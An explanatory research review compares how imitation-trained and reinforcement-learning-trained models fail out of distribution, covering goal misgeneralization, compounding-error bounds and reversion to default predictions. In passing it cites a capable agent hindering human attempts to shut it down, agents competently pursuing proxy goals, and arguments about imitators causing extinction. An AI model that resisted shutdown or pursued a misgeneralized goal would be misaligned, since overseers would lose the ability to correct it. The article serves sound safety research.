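# How imitation-trained and RL-trained models fail outside their training distribution: breakdown or competent pursuit of the wrong goal

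## Two training methods and two kinds of failure

Machine-learning systems often perform worse in situations unlike those in their training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). AI safety researchers ask how systems fail in these situations as well as how often. A common view is that models trained to imitate examples break down, while models trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which learn from rewards, stay competent but pursue the wrong goal.

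An agent trained by reinforcement learning can fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent in the game CoinRun for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it and continued to the end of the level. A driver trained to copy people tends to go off course without pursuing any other goal. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, taught a network to steer from recordings of human driving. They warned that a car trained only on those recordings would slowly drift off the road, because the network must also learn to recover from mistakes. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, found that an imitation-trained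 driver started near the road's edge steered too little and left the drivable surface. The steering can also become erratic. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that the network's predictions may degrade rapidly once small mistakes have carried the car away from the situations in its recordings.

### What each method optimizes

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. For a self-driving car, s might be a camera image and a a steering angle. For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next word or word fragment.

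Imitation training is supervised training to reproduce recorded outputs or actions. Its simplest form for agents is behaviour cloning (BC), which uses a data set D of situations paired with the action an expert took in each. For a choice among separate actions, Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the standard objective:

minimize the average, over pairs (s, a) in D, of −ln π(a | s)

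The term −ln π(a | s) penalizes the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. It does not depend on what happens after the action. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model applies the same penalty to each word of the example responses.

RL trains a policy on the rewards that actions earn, usually the policy's own actions:

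maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the sequences of events that the policy itself produces. In CoinRun, the agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else, and it was never told which button to press.

The behaviour cloning formula scores how well the policy matches the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visited. The RL formula scores results, averaged over the situations the policy itself reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a clear example from Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so its recordings never showed the character pressed up against one.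 The cloned player often got stuck in that position, and more recordings from the same expert did not help.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy encounters in use and those it encountered in training. It can come from a change in the environment, as when the researchers moved the coin, or from the policy's own actions, as with the drifting car, where each small error makes the next situation less familiar. An imitator can therefore encounter unfamiliar situations even when the environment hasn't changed. RL on the policy's own behaviour covers many of those situations during training, but it gives no such protection when the environment itself changes.

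### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways in which a policy that behaves well in training can fail outside it. In capability misgeneralization, or capability failure, the policy acts incompetently in the new situation. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one. That goal is often a proxy goal, one that earned high reward because it coincided with the intended goal during training.

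The distinction goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which pointed out that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective does not. Its example is an RL agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate reliably to either the doors or the red objects. A footnote adds that it might also fail to generalize at all.

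*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short companion note, describes this with two axes, one for how robust a system's capabilities are and one for how robustly it stays aligned with the intended objective. Robustness is usually treated as a single measure of how well a system keeps working outside its training distribution. Mikulik noted that the failures on the two axes correspond to what Paul Christiano had earlier called benign and malign failures. On this view, making capabilities more robust helps only if the objective is robust too.

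Mikulik conceded that the two axes had no obvious grounding in measurable quantities. Researchers tried to provide that grounding in two later papers. Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of a recorded path τ through an environment under two assumptions. The probability is p_agt(τ) if the policy is treated as an agent seeking some reward, and p_dev(τ) if it is treated as a device following a fixed rule. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it in a way that also covers systems trained without RL. The model's behaviour must be consistent with some goal other than the intended one, and the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it would perform the task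 after a little tuning. If the model lacks that capability, they count the case as a capability failure.

Some failures are hard to classify even with these definitions. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, readers disagreed over whether an image classifier that misclassifies pandas has lost a capability or has the wrong objective. One pointed out that if an observer assumes a poor planner is a perfect one, its mistakes will look like the pursuit of some odd goal. Langosco and colleagues also regard the two failures as hard to separate in supervised learning, where there is no natural counterpart to the reward function for defining a model's "goal". Imitation training is supervised learning, so the same difficulty applies to claims about imitators. For example, the cloned driver of Rowe and colleagues holds a fast, straight course and rear-ends a stopped car. They explain the crash by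 saying that the driver never learned to brake for a car coming to a stop. This is the simpler explanation, though the driver could also be described as competently pursuing the goal "keep going".

### Why a competent failure can be worse

Shah and colleagues give the clearest example. They trained an RL agent to move through a 3D world full of obstacles and rewarded it for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner bot demonstrated that order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert and accumulated a large negative reward, even though its observations included the reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

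Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent risks only accidents. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans using learned models of reward and of how the world changes. Improving the world model should make capability failures rarer, but if the reward model is systematically biased, it also makes the policy better at reaching the wrong outcome. Mikulik gives the example of a capable agent that hinders human attempts to shut it down, and suggests that for some systems, total confusion in new situations might be preferable to this.

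These arguments matter most for very capable systems. A car can be dangerous through incompetence alone. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that cloning errors can accumulate on a highway and lead to off-road driving and collisions.

### The common view as two claims

The common view combines two claims, and one could be true even if the other is false. The imitation claim is that imitation-trained models suffer capability failures on unfamiliar inputs. The RL claim is that when RL-trained models fail on unfamiliar inputs, they fail through goal misgeneralization.

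An imitator that stays effective in a situation its examples did not cover would be evidence against the imitation claim. The strongest such evidence is an imitator that competently follows a wrong rule there. One that simply copes also counts, but only against the blunt claim that imitators break down, not against the milder claim that when they fail, they fail by breaking down. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports a case of coping. In the CARLA driving simulator, a cloned driver was seen to leave the lane or the road, steer back, find the lane again and resume its route. The only displaced states identified in its training data were starting positions up to 0.25 metres and 3 degrees off, far smaller than the deviations it recovered from. The paper reports this observation without a success rate, and proposes measuring one by starting the car 1 to 3 metres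 off centre and recording how often and how fast it recovers.

RL agents that achieve nothing in new situations would be evidence against the RL claim. The sphere-visiting agent is one example, since it got stuck near the top of the map when Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down. An RL agent that keeps both its skill and the intended goal has not failed, so it isn't evidence either way.

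Single cases refute only the claim that a training method always fails in one way. Most people who hold the common view presumably mean that each method tends to fail in one way, and testing that requires counting each kind of failure. To attribute a difference to the training method, an experiment would also have to keep the task, the network and the training situations as similar as possible.

*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that imitation learners pose little existential risk, unlike RL agents and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* counters that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should learn to approximate the planning process. Such a model might then plan competently in situations nobody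 demonstrated, possibly towards the wrong goal. Which argument holds depends on whether a good imitator learns a list of responses or the procedure that generated them.

### Three meanings of "coherent"

Writers often say that RL agents fail "coherently" and imitators "incoherently". "Coherent" can refer to three different properties here. Legible output makes sense to a reader, whether or not it is right. A repeatable error recurs when the same model runs again on the same input. Behaviour is goal-consistent when one goal, or one ranking of outcomes, describes it well across different situations.

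A model can have any one of these without the others. For example, a model might write routes to the railway station for a delivery robot, using city maps that weren't in its training data, and the robot might be able to execute strings no person could read.

- The model might write clear directions that change with every run and end at places with nothing in common. Its output is legible, and it has neither of the other properties.
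- It might return the same unreadable string whenever it receives the same map, and across maps the robot might stop at places with nothing in common. Its errors are repeatable and nothing more.
- It might write unreadable strings that take the robot efficiently, on every map, either to the station or to a park, with the choice varying from run to run. One ranking fits all of this behaviour: station and park tie for first place, ahead of everywhere else. Yet a mistaken trip to the park need not recur on a second run.

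Goal misgeneralization requires only that behaviour be consistent with a goal, so neither garbled text nor a repeated wrong answer proves whether a model has one. The standard must still be stricter than finding some goal that fits. Hubinger and colleagues remark that any object, even a bottle cap, trivially optimizes the objective of behaving exactly as it does. A goal explains behaviour only if it describes what a model does in many situations more briefly than a list would.

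### Systems that combine the two methods

Few modern systems are trained purely by either method. A reply in the LessWrong thread *does reducing the amount of rl for a given capability level* points out that one can turn each method into the other. RL can simulate ordinary language-model training if the reward is the negative of the next-word prediction loss. Conversely, one can train a second model to imitate an RL-trained policy, and it is unclear why the imitator would be any safer than the original.

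Rowe and colleagues used the second of those approaches to build a driver. They trained a teacher to drive by RL, then trained a camera-based student to copy it in situations the student had reached itself. When started near the edge of the road, the student slowed, turned and recovered, while the driver cloned from human recordings drifted off. The comparison cannot show that RL itself made the student robust, because both drivers learned by imitation and they differed both in their teachers and in their use of on-policy data, meaning data that the model produces itself during training.

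Large language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a vast, largely human-written collection, then usually add supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, followed by RL. The first two stages are both imitation. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes all cutting-edge language models of its time as RL agents kept close to a purely predictive "base policy" by a penalty that grows as their choices diverge from the predictor's. When such a model fails on an unfamiliar prompt, the cause may be the habits it acquired from text, the reward, or the interaction between them. Experiments that compare an "SFT model" with an "RL model" normally start both from the same pretrained predictor, so they measure the effect of the last stage of training on a model that had already learned most of what it knows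 by imitation.

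## What theory predicts outside the training distribution

The common view that imitators break down outside their training distribution while RL agents competently pursue wrong goals does not follow from the arguments used to support it. It rests partly on mathematical bounds on how far an imitator's small errors can grow during a long task, and also on an informal argument that RL teaches a policy to bring about outcomes but doesn't determine which outcomes it will seek in a new situation. Both arguments are sound within their limits.

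### How a cloned policy's errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from a cloned policy's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Their result applies to a task of T steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and a clone that picks a different action from the expert's with average probability ε in the situations the expert visits.

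Until its first mistake, the clone is in situations the expert might also have reached, so the error rate ε applies. After a mistake it may be somewhere the demonstrations do not cover, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most εT, and that mistake can spoil at most T steps. Compared with the expert, the expected extra cost is therefore at most

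εT × T = εT²

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

The policy now learns what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to. The extra cost is at most uεT, where ε is the policy's error rate in those situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T. But if a mistake is irreparable, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

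With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the bound is 100 for cloning and 1 for DAgger. The cloning bound is vacuous here because each of the 100 steps adds at most 1 to the total, so even a policy that failed at every step would satisfy it. *Projected Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about a similar bound for learners that train on corrected answers. The cloning bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T. At ε = 0.001, it is 10, compared with 0.1 for DAgger.

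Compounding can still be severe when the bound is vacuous. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use must predict from its own previous output. With an error rate of 0.01 in training, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if the error rate had stayed at 0.01 in use.

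DAgger uses no rewards. The policy still learns by copying the expert's actions, and the only change is that the situations come from the policy's own behavior. Its protection against compounding errors therefore comes from on-policy data, which RL normally uses and imitation can use too.

### When longer tasks do not make cloning worse

Plain cloning sometimes avoids the problem without any on-policy data. Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that its guarantee need not depend on the length of the task. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result, which concerns clones trained with the penalty −ln π(a | s). Summed over a demonstration, this penalty measures how improbable the expert's entire sequence of actions is under the clone's policy, so minimizing it fits whole sequences as well as single steps.

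Suppose the learner chooses from a set of |Π| policies that includes the expert's. With n demonstrations, the squared distance between the clone's distribution over whole runs and the expert's shrinks in proportion to ln|Π| / n. The task length T does not appear in this rate. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the clone's expected loss is at most a constant times this squared distance times R, the largest total reward a run can earn. For a maths problem marked only right or wrong, R is 1 however long the solution is. If every step can earn or lose a point, R is T, and the loss can still grow in proportion to T.

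This is compatible with the εT² bound because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more examples of the expert's actions, so the error rate per step can fall as T rises. A clone that departs from the expert's behaviour in 5% of runs can lose at most 5 percentage points of success on a pass-or-fail task, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

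The guarantee fails when the learner cannot represent the expert, for example when a small language model imitates a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for next-token prediction, a form of behaviour cloning in which a model learns to predict the next word fragment. The paper gives cases where the best available model is within a squared distance d of the expert's distribution over whole texts, but next-token training picks a model whose squared distance is of order dT, up to a maximum. A method that avoids this growth exists in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. In the worst case, every method that adds up a loss token by token is subject to this growth, including methods that use on-policy data.

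Mistakes by the expert can also bring back the dependence on task length. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert who acts at random with probability η at each step, and a learner meant to perform as well as the expert would without the random actions. At η = 0.05, only about 6 in 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps contain no random action. The number of demonstrations cloning needs grows exponentially with the task length T, roughly as (1 − η)^−T. If the learner instead acts for itself and the same expert advises it in the situations it reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to T².

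They tested this on two tasks. One was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher whose outputs were corrupt 20% of the time. The other was solving school maths problems, with a teacher language model that sampled its answers unusually randomly. On-policy training substantially outperformed cloning on both. The method is a form of imitation, like DAgger, and a variant of on-policy distillation, in which a student model produces answers and a teacher model assesses them step by step.

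### Why continuous actions are harder to clone

An imitation-trained model can copy an expert's choice of word or button exactly, but it can only approximate a continuous action such as a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions are continuous, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. On the tasks they construct, the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a fixed cap, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 at 100 steps and about 17,300 at 200.

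The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations do not reveal which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that imitates closely therefore risks destabilizing its system, which makes small errors grow into large ones. In simulations of such a system, doing nothing or acting at random produced larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both did better than every learned policy.

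The result covers any algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy whose actions depend only on the current situation and vary randomly by the same amount everywhere. This includes offline RL, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without trying anything out. In unstable systems, where disturbances can grow, every algorithm that learns only from expert recordings has exponentially growing error on at least one task. The vulnerability therefore comes from learning without interaction, and adding rewards to the recordings does not remove it.

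Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids severe compounding errors if the expert's runs cover enough different situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed how to produce such data by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the recordings include small errors and the expert's corrections. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more complex methods that, like DAgger, collect data repeatedly.

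Zhang and colleagues also proved that action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at a time, prevents exponential growth in stable systems. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that policies which choose a new action at every step, but base it on an earlier situation, perform about as well, so making fewer decisions does not fully explain the benefit of chunking. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that, under another set of stability conditions, the loss grows only linearly with task length if the clone's behaviour changes gradually from one situation to the next.

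All of these guarantees assume that the clone acts in the same environment as the expert, so they don't apply when the environment itself changes.

### Why RL might produce goal-consistent behaviour

RL makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than usual. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps early and one that jumps late both earn a reward of 10 if they reach the coin, so RL treats the two jumps alike, whereas cloning would penalize whichever jump differed from the expert's. Successful runs have the outcome in common, and training reinforces whatever produces it.

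The agent's own mistakes also put it in awkward positions during training, and it earns the reward only if it still reaches the coin. After enough practice, it may reach the same outcome from many starting points and by many routes. A single goal then describes its behaviour well. If the training levels vary widely, a network may also learn a general procedure for reaching the coin more easily than a separate response to each situation.

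The reward does not settle which goal the agent learns. Let R₁ be a reward for touching the coin and R₂ a reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In training, the coin is always at that end, so suppose that the two rewards are equal in every situation the agent can reach. Then for every policy,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R₁ ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R₂ ]

Training on R₁ is therefore the same process as training on R₂, so no amount of training can favour one goal over the other. The outcome depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

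This argument explains how RL can lead to goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't show that RL always will. If there are few training levels, a policy can earn full reward by memorizing a response to each situation, and it may then be incompetent in a new level. Practice in recovering from mistakes doesn't guarantee competence in a changed environment either. For example, the sphere-visiting agent failed when its view was flipped.

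### The bounds do not distinguish between kinds of failure

A car trained to imitate a driver who always goes to the railway station might one day take a wrong turn. It could then drift into a ditch, which is a capability failure, or drive skilfully to a park and stop there. If every step off the correct route adds 1 to the loss, both failures add the same loss per step, and the εT² bound covers both.

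The bound holds for any cost between 0 and 1. An engineer could set the cost to 1 whenever the car is stuck, or instead to 1 whenever it is driving competently towards the wrong place. The driver never does either, so the clone's expected cost is at most εT² in both cases. The bound limits both failures equally and doesn't predict which is more likely.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help, and does so less and less often as it learns. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the paper puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting instead. The event could be a crash or the competent pursuit of a specific wrong goal. The result depends on the demonstrator being available to answer, so it doesn't apply to a policy that developers train once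 and then place in a new environment without a demonstrator.

### Demonstrations also leave the goal open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from an expert's behaviour which reward the expert is pursuing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analysed how far this is possible. Several reward functions often fit the demonstrations equally well, even with unlimited data. A trivial example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

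The same ambiguity arises in CoinRun. Recordings of an expert who always collects a coin at the right-hand end fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end". A clone could match the recorded actions equally well with either rule, so the recordings don't determine what it should do once the coin has moved.

Human demonstrators add a further difficulty, which Filan (2020) discusses in an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. People fall short of their own goals, and observers do not know exactly how. Someone who always arrives late for meetings may not care about punctuality, or may care but underestimate how long the walk takes. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer must assume something about their errors to infer their goal.

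Demonstrations show how an expert does the task, so they can rule out a shortcut that earns full reward but that no expert would take. A reward may apply to more situations, since "win the game" still defines success in a chess position that no human player would have reached. But neither guarantees that the learner will acquire the intended goal. An imitation-trained model may also base its actions on a cue that merely accompanies the expert's real reason for acting, an error known as causal confusion.

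This ambiguity might be harmless in a clone that has no goal and has only learned which actions go with which situations, but it is much less clear whether a capable imitator fits that description.

### Imitating an expert who has a goal

An imitator can repeat what the expert did in familiar situations, but what the expert would do in an unfamiliar one depends on the expert's goal. Suppose an imitator is trained on a driver's trips to the station, and the usual road is then closed for the first time. The driver's past turns don't include the detour, so to predict it, the imitator must in effect work out which open roads lead to the station. An imitator that generalizes well from a goal-directed expert may therefore have to model the expert's goal and plan towards it.

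It could also infer the wrong goal. If the station is next to a park, the recordings may fit both destinations, and the ambiguity may matter only when the closure sends the car round to the far side of the park. An imitator that had inferred that the park was the destination would find an efficient route there and stop. This would be goal misgeneralization without any RL. If the argument is right, a weak imitator will tend to break down in new situations, while a stronger one can competently pursue the wrong goal. The kind of failure would then depend on how well the model generalizes as well as on how its developers trained it.

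One reply is that a copied goal is not really the imitator's own. If a person changes aims, an assistant imitating them will change too, so it is better described as following the person than as pursuing either aim. This is plausible for a system that keeps learning from the person, but a network whose training has ended would probably continue with the old aim unless it had also learned how the person decides to change.

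Another reply is that an imitator that is uncertain what the person would do could wait or ask. Systems like that of Cohen and colleagues do ask, but standard behaviour cloning has no such step. The network gives some probability to every action in every situation, however unfamiliar, and the resulting behaviour may not resemble what the person would have done.

Imitation may also limit how much damage a wrong goal can do. Getting better at imitation should make a model a more accurate copy of a person with ordinary abilities, not better than that person at achieving its aims. This is a good reason to expect less extreme outcomes from imitation than from RL that rewards ever greater success. But goal misgeneralization does not require superhuman ability, since a car that drives only as well as its human teacher can still take its passengers to the wrong place.

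*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, responds to six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell apart from a person. This argument is stronger against catastrophe than against goal misgeneralization, because people often pursue mistaken aims competently and an accurate imitator could do the same. It also assumes that the imitation stays accurate, which is uncertain in situations unlike the training data.

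## Experiments on supervised predictors given unfamiliar inputs

Supervised predictors often fail predictably on unfamiliar inputs, by falling back on a default answer that depends on their training data. Imitation-trained policies are supervised predictors too, so this bears on the claim that imitators break down outside their training distribution. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, because researchers can gradually make an image less familiar and watch how the answers change. Earlier research had suggested instead that neural networks become erratic and confidently wrong.

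### Early evidence of confident errors

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that networks misclassified with high confidence. The algorithm altered images at random and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in some category. With a network that recognizes handwritten digits, median confidence reached 99.99%, although the images looked nothing like digits to people. With AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, images made of regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88%, while images built pixel by pixel reached only 22%.

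Newer networks have the same weakness. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the pixel-by-pixel attack on the classifier ViT-B/16 and reached 95% confidence. They also devised a simpler attack that starts from a black image and changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time, keeping each change that raises confidence in a target category. It reached 98% confidence on another network, ResNet-50, after changing about 1% of the pixels. These experiments show that unrecognizable images can produce confident errors, but not how common such errors are, because the algorithms searched for them. The simpler attack made up to 50,000 attempts per image.

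A mathematical result made the problem seem more general. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied classifiers built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a classifier almost certain of some category. The network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so as an input grows within one of them, the leading category's score pulls ahead of the others in proportion. With two categories, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the difference between their scores. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

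Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on images, which the theorem does not directly cover because pixel values have a maximum. Their standard network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of the same kind, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, but still far above the 10% per category that would indicate complete uncertainty. When they also trained the network to give every category equal probability on noise images, its confidence on noise fell to 10% with no loss of accuracy on photographs.

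A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. With every method, accuracy and calibration worsened as the data moved further from the training distribution. On images from an entirely different data set, most of the digit classifiers were wrong with high confidence. On entirely unfamiliar text, though, most methods gave lower confidence than on familiar text.

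Overconfidence under shift has become less severe in some image models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent models were underconfident on familiar images and better calibrated on shifted ones. Shift still tended to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

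### The optimal constant solution

The search for confident errors can obscure what networks usually do. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, found that predictions often converge on a single value as inputs become less familiar. That value is often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution (OCS). For a training set with N labels yᵢ and a loss function L, it is the constant c that minimizes

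(1/N) Σᵢ L(c, yᵢ)

A classifier usually trains on the same penalty as behaviour cloning, −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. If 70% of the training photographs show dogs, 20% cats and 10% birds, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is to answer 70% dog, 20% cat and 10% bird for every photograph. The average penalty for that answer is 0.80, compared with 1.10 for giving each animal the same probability and 1.40 for giving 98% to dog and 1% to each of the others.

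A network that had fully reverted to the OCS would output "dog, 70%" for every unfamiliar photograph. If those photographs had the same mix of animals as the training data, the network would be right 70% of the time and so well calibrated, but its outputs would carry no information about any particular photograph. If they all showed birds, it would be wrong every time with 70% confidence. Reversion to a default can therefore produce confident errors when one label dominates the training data.

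Kang and colleagues tested three loss functions, each with a different OCS:

| Loss function | What the network predicts | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (−ln p) | A probability for each category | Each category's share of the training labels |
| Mean squared error | A number, such as the reward for an action | The average of that number in training |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A number and its uncertainty | The average and spread of the training labels |

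In these experiments, networks were trained on eight data sets and tested on less familiar versions of the same tasks. Networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches, artworks or corrupted photographs of the same kinds of object. Others assessed skin lesions in patients from different countries than those in the training data, estimated the ages of people in blurred portraits, or classified Amazon reviews by users who were not in the training data. The image networks were convolutional (ResNet and VGG), and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

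To score how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The score is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct source, which is 0.5 if it can't tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the OCS. For networks trained on mean squared error, they used the squared difference. For the others, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

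As the score rose, the predictions moved closer to the OCS fairly consistently across data sets, loss functions and architectures. Networks that predicted their own uncertainty output larger uncertainty values on unfamiliar inputs, as the OCS hypothesis implies. This counts against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make a network's outputs smaller.

The measurements have some weaknesses. A test set containing only one kind of training image would get a high unfamiliarity score, even though the network might classify it well. The distances are comparable only between test sets with similar mixes of labels. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice could itself have moved the average prediction towards the OCS.

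### Why unfamiliar inputs produce the default

Each layer of a network multiplies the signal it receives, φ, by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b, called a bias. The constant is the same for every input. Kang and colleagues explain the drift towards the OCS as follows:

1. Training leaves the weights responsive mainly to a small set of patterns, which familiar inputs produce.
2. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that overlap less with that set, so Wφ is smaller.
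3. The signal shrinks further as it passes through later layers.
4. The constants do not shrink, so they come to determine most of the output.
5. The output that the constants produce by themselves is close to the OCS.

Suppose that the constants alone give probabilities of 70% for "dog", 20% for "cat" and 10% for "bird", and that a familiar picture of a bird adds a signal of 6 to the score for "bird". This multiplies the relative weight of "bird" by e⁶, or about 403, so the weights become 0.7, 0.2 and 40.3, and the network gives "bird" a probability of 98%. If an unfamiliar drawing of a bird adds a signal of only 0.6, the probabilities are 65% for "dog", 18% for "cat" and 17% for "bird". The network's top answer is then "dog", although the drawing has raised the probability of "bird" from 10% to 17%.

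Kang and colleagues measured these quantities in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signals in later layers shrank and overlapped less with the weights. They then calculated what the networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the OCS. In a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, the signal weakened in the same way when the inputs were sketches and artworks.

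They also proved, for a simplified class of ReLU networks, that signals must lie in a narrow set of directions to stay large through every layer. If the last layer of such a network has a bias, that bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between categories. It approximates the OCS if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

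This is consistent with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because they multiplied the input by ever larger numbers, which makes the signal grow, while blurred photographs and sketches have ordinary pixel values and tend to produce a weaker signal. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that runaway predictions occur mainly in networks that have unbounded outputs and lack normalization layers, which keep internal signals within a limited range. For example, a ReLU network that has learned x² for values between −3 and 3 continues in roughly a straight line beyond them, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36. But normalization cannot fully explain the return to a default, because Kang and colleagues observed similar internal patterns in networks without it.

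### When the pattern fails

Adversarial inputs, which researchers alter to cause errors, can move predictions away from the OCS. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits this way and found that the signals inside the network became larger than for ordinary digits. They suggest that the alterations align the image with the network's weights. The same explanation could apply to the fooling images, which an algorithm selected for their effect on the network.

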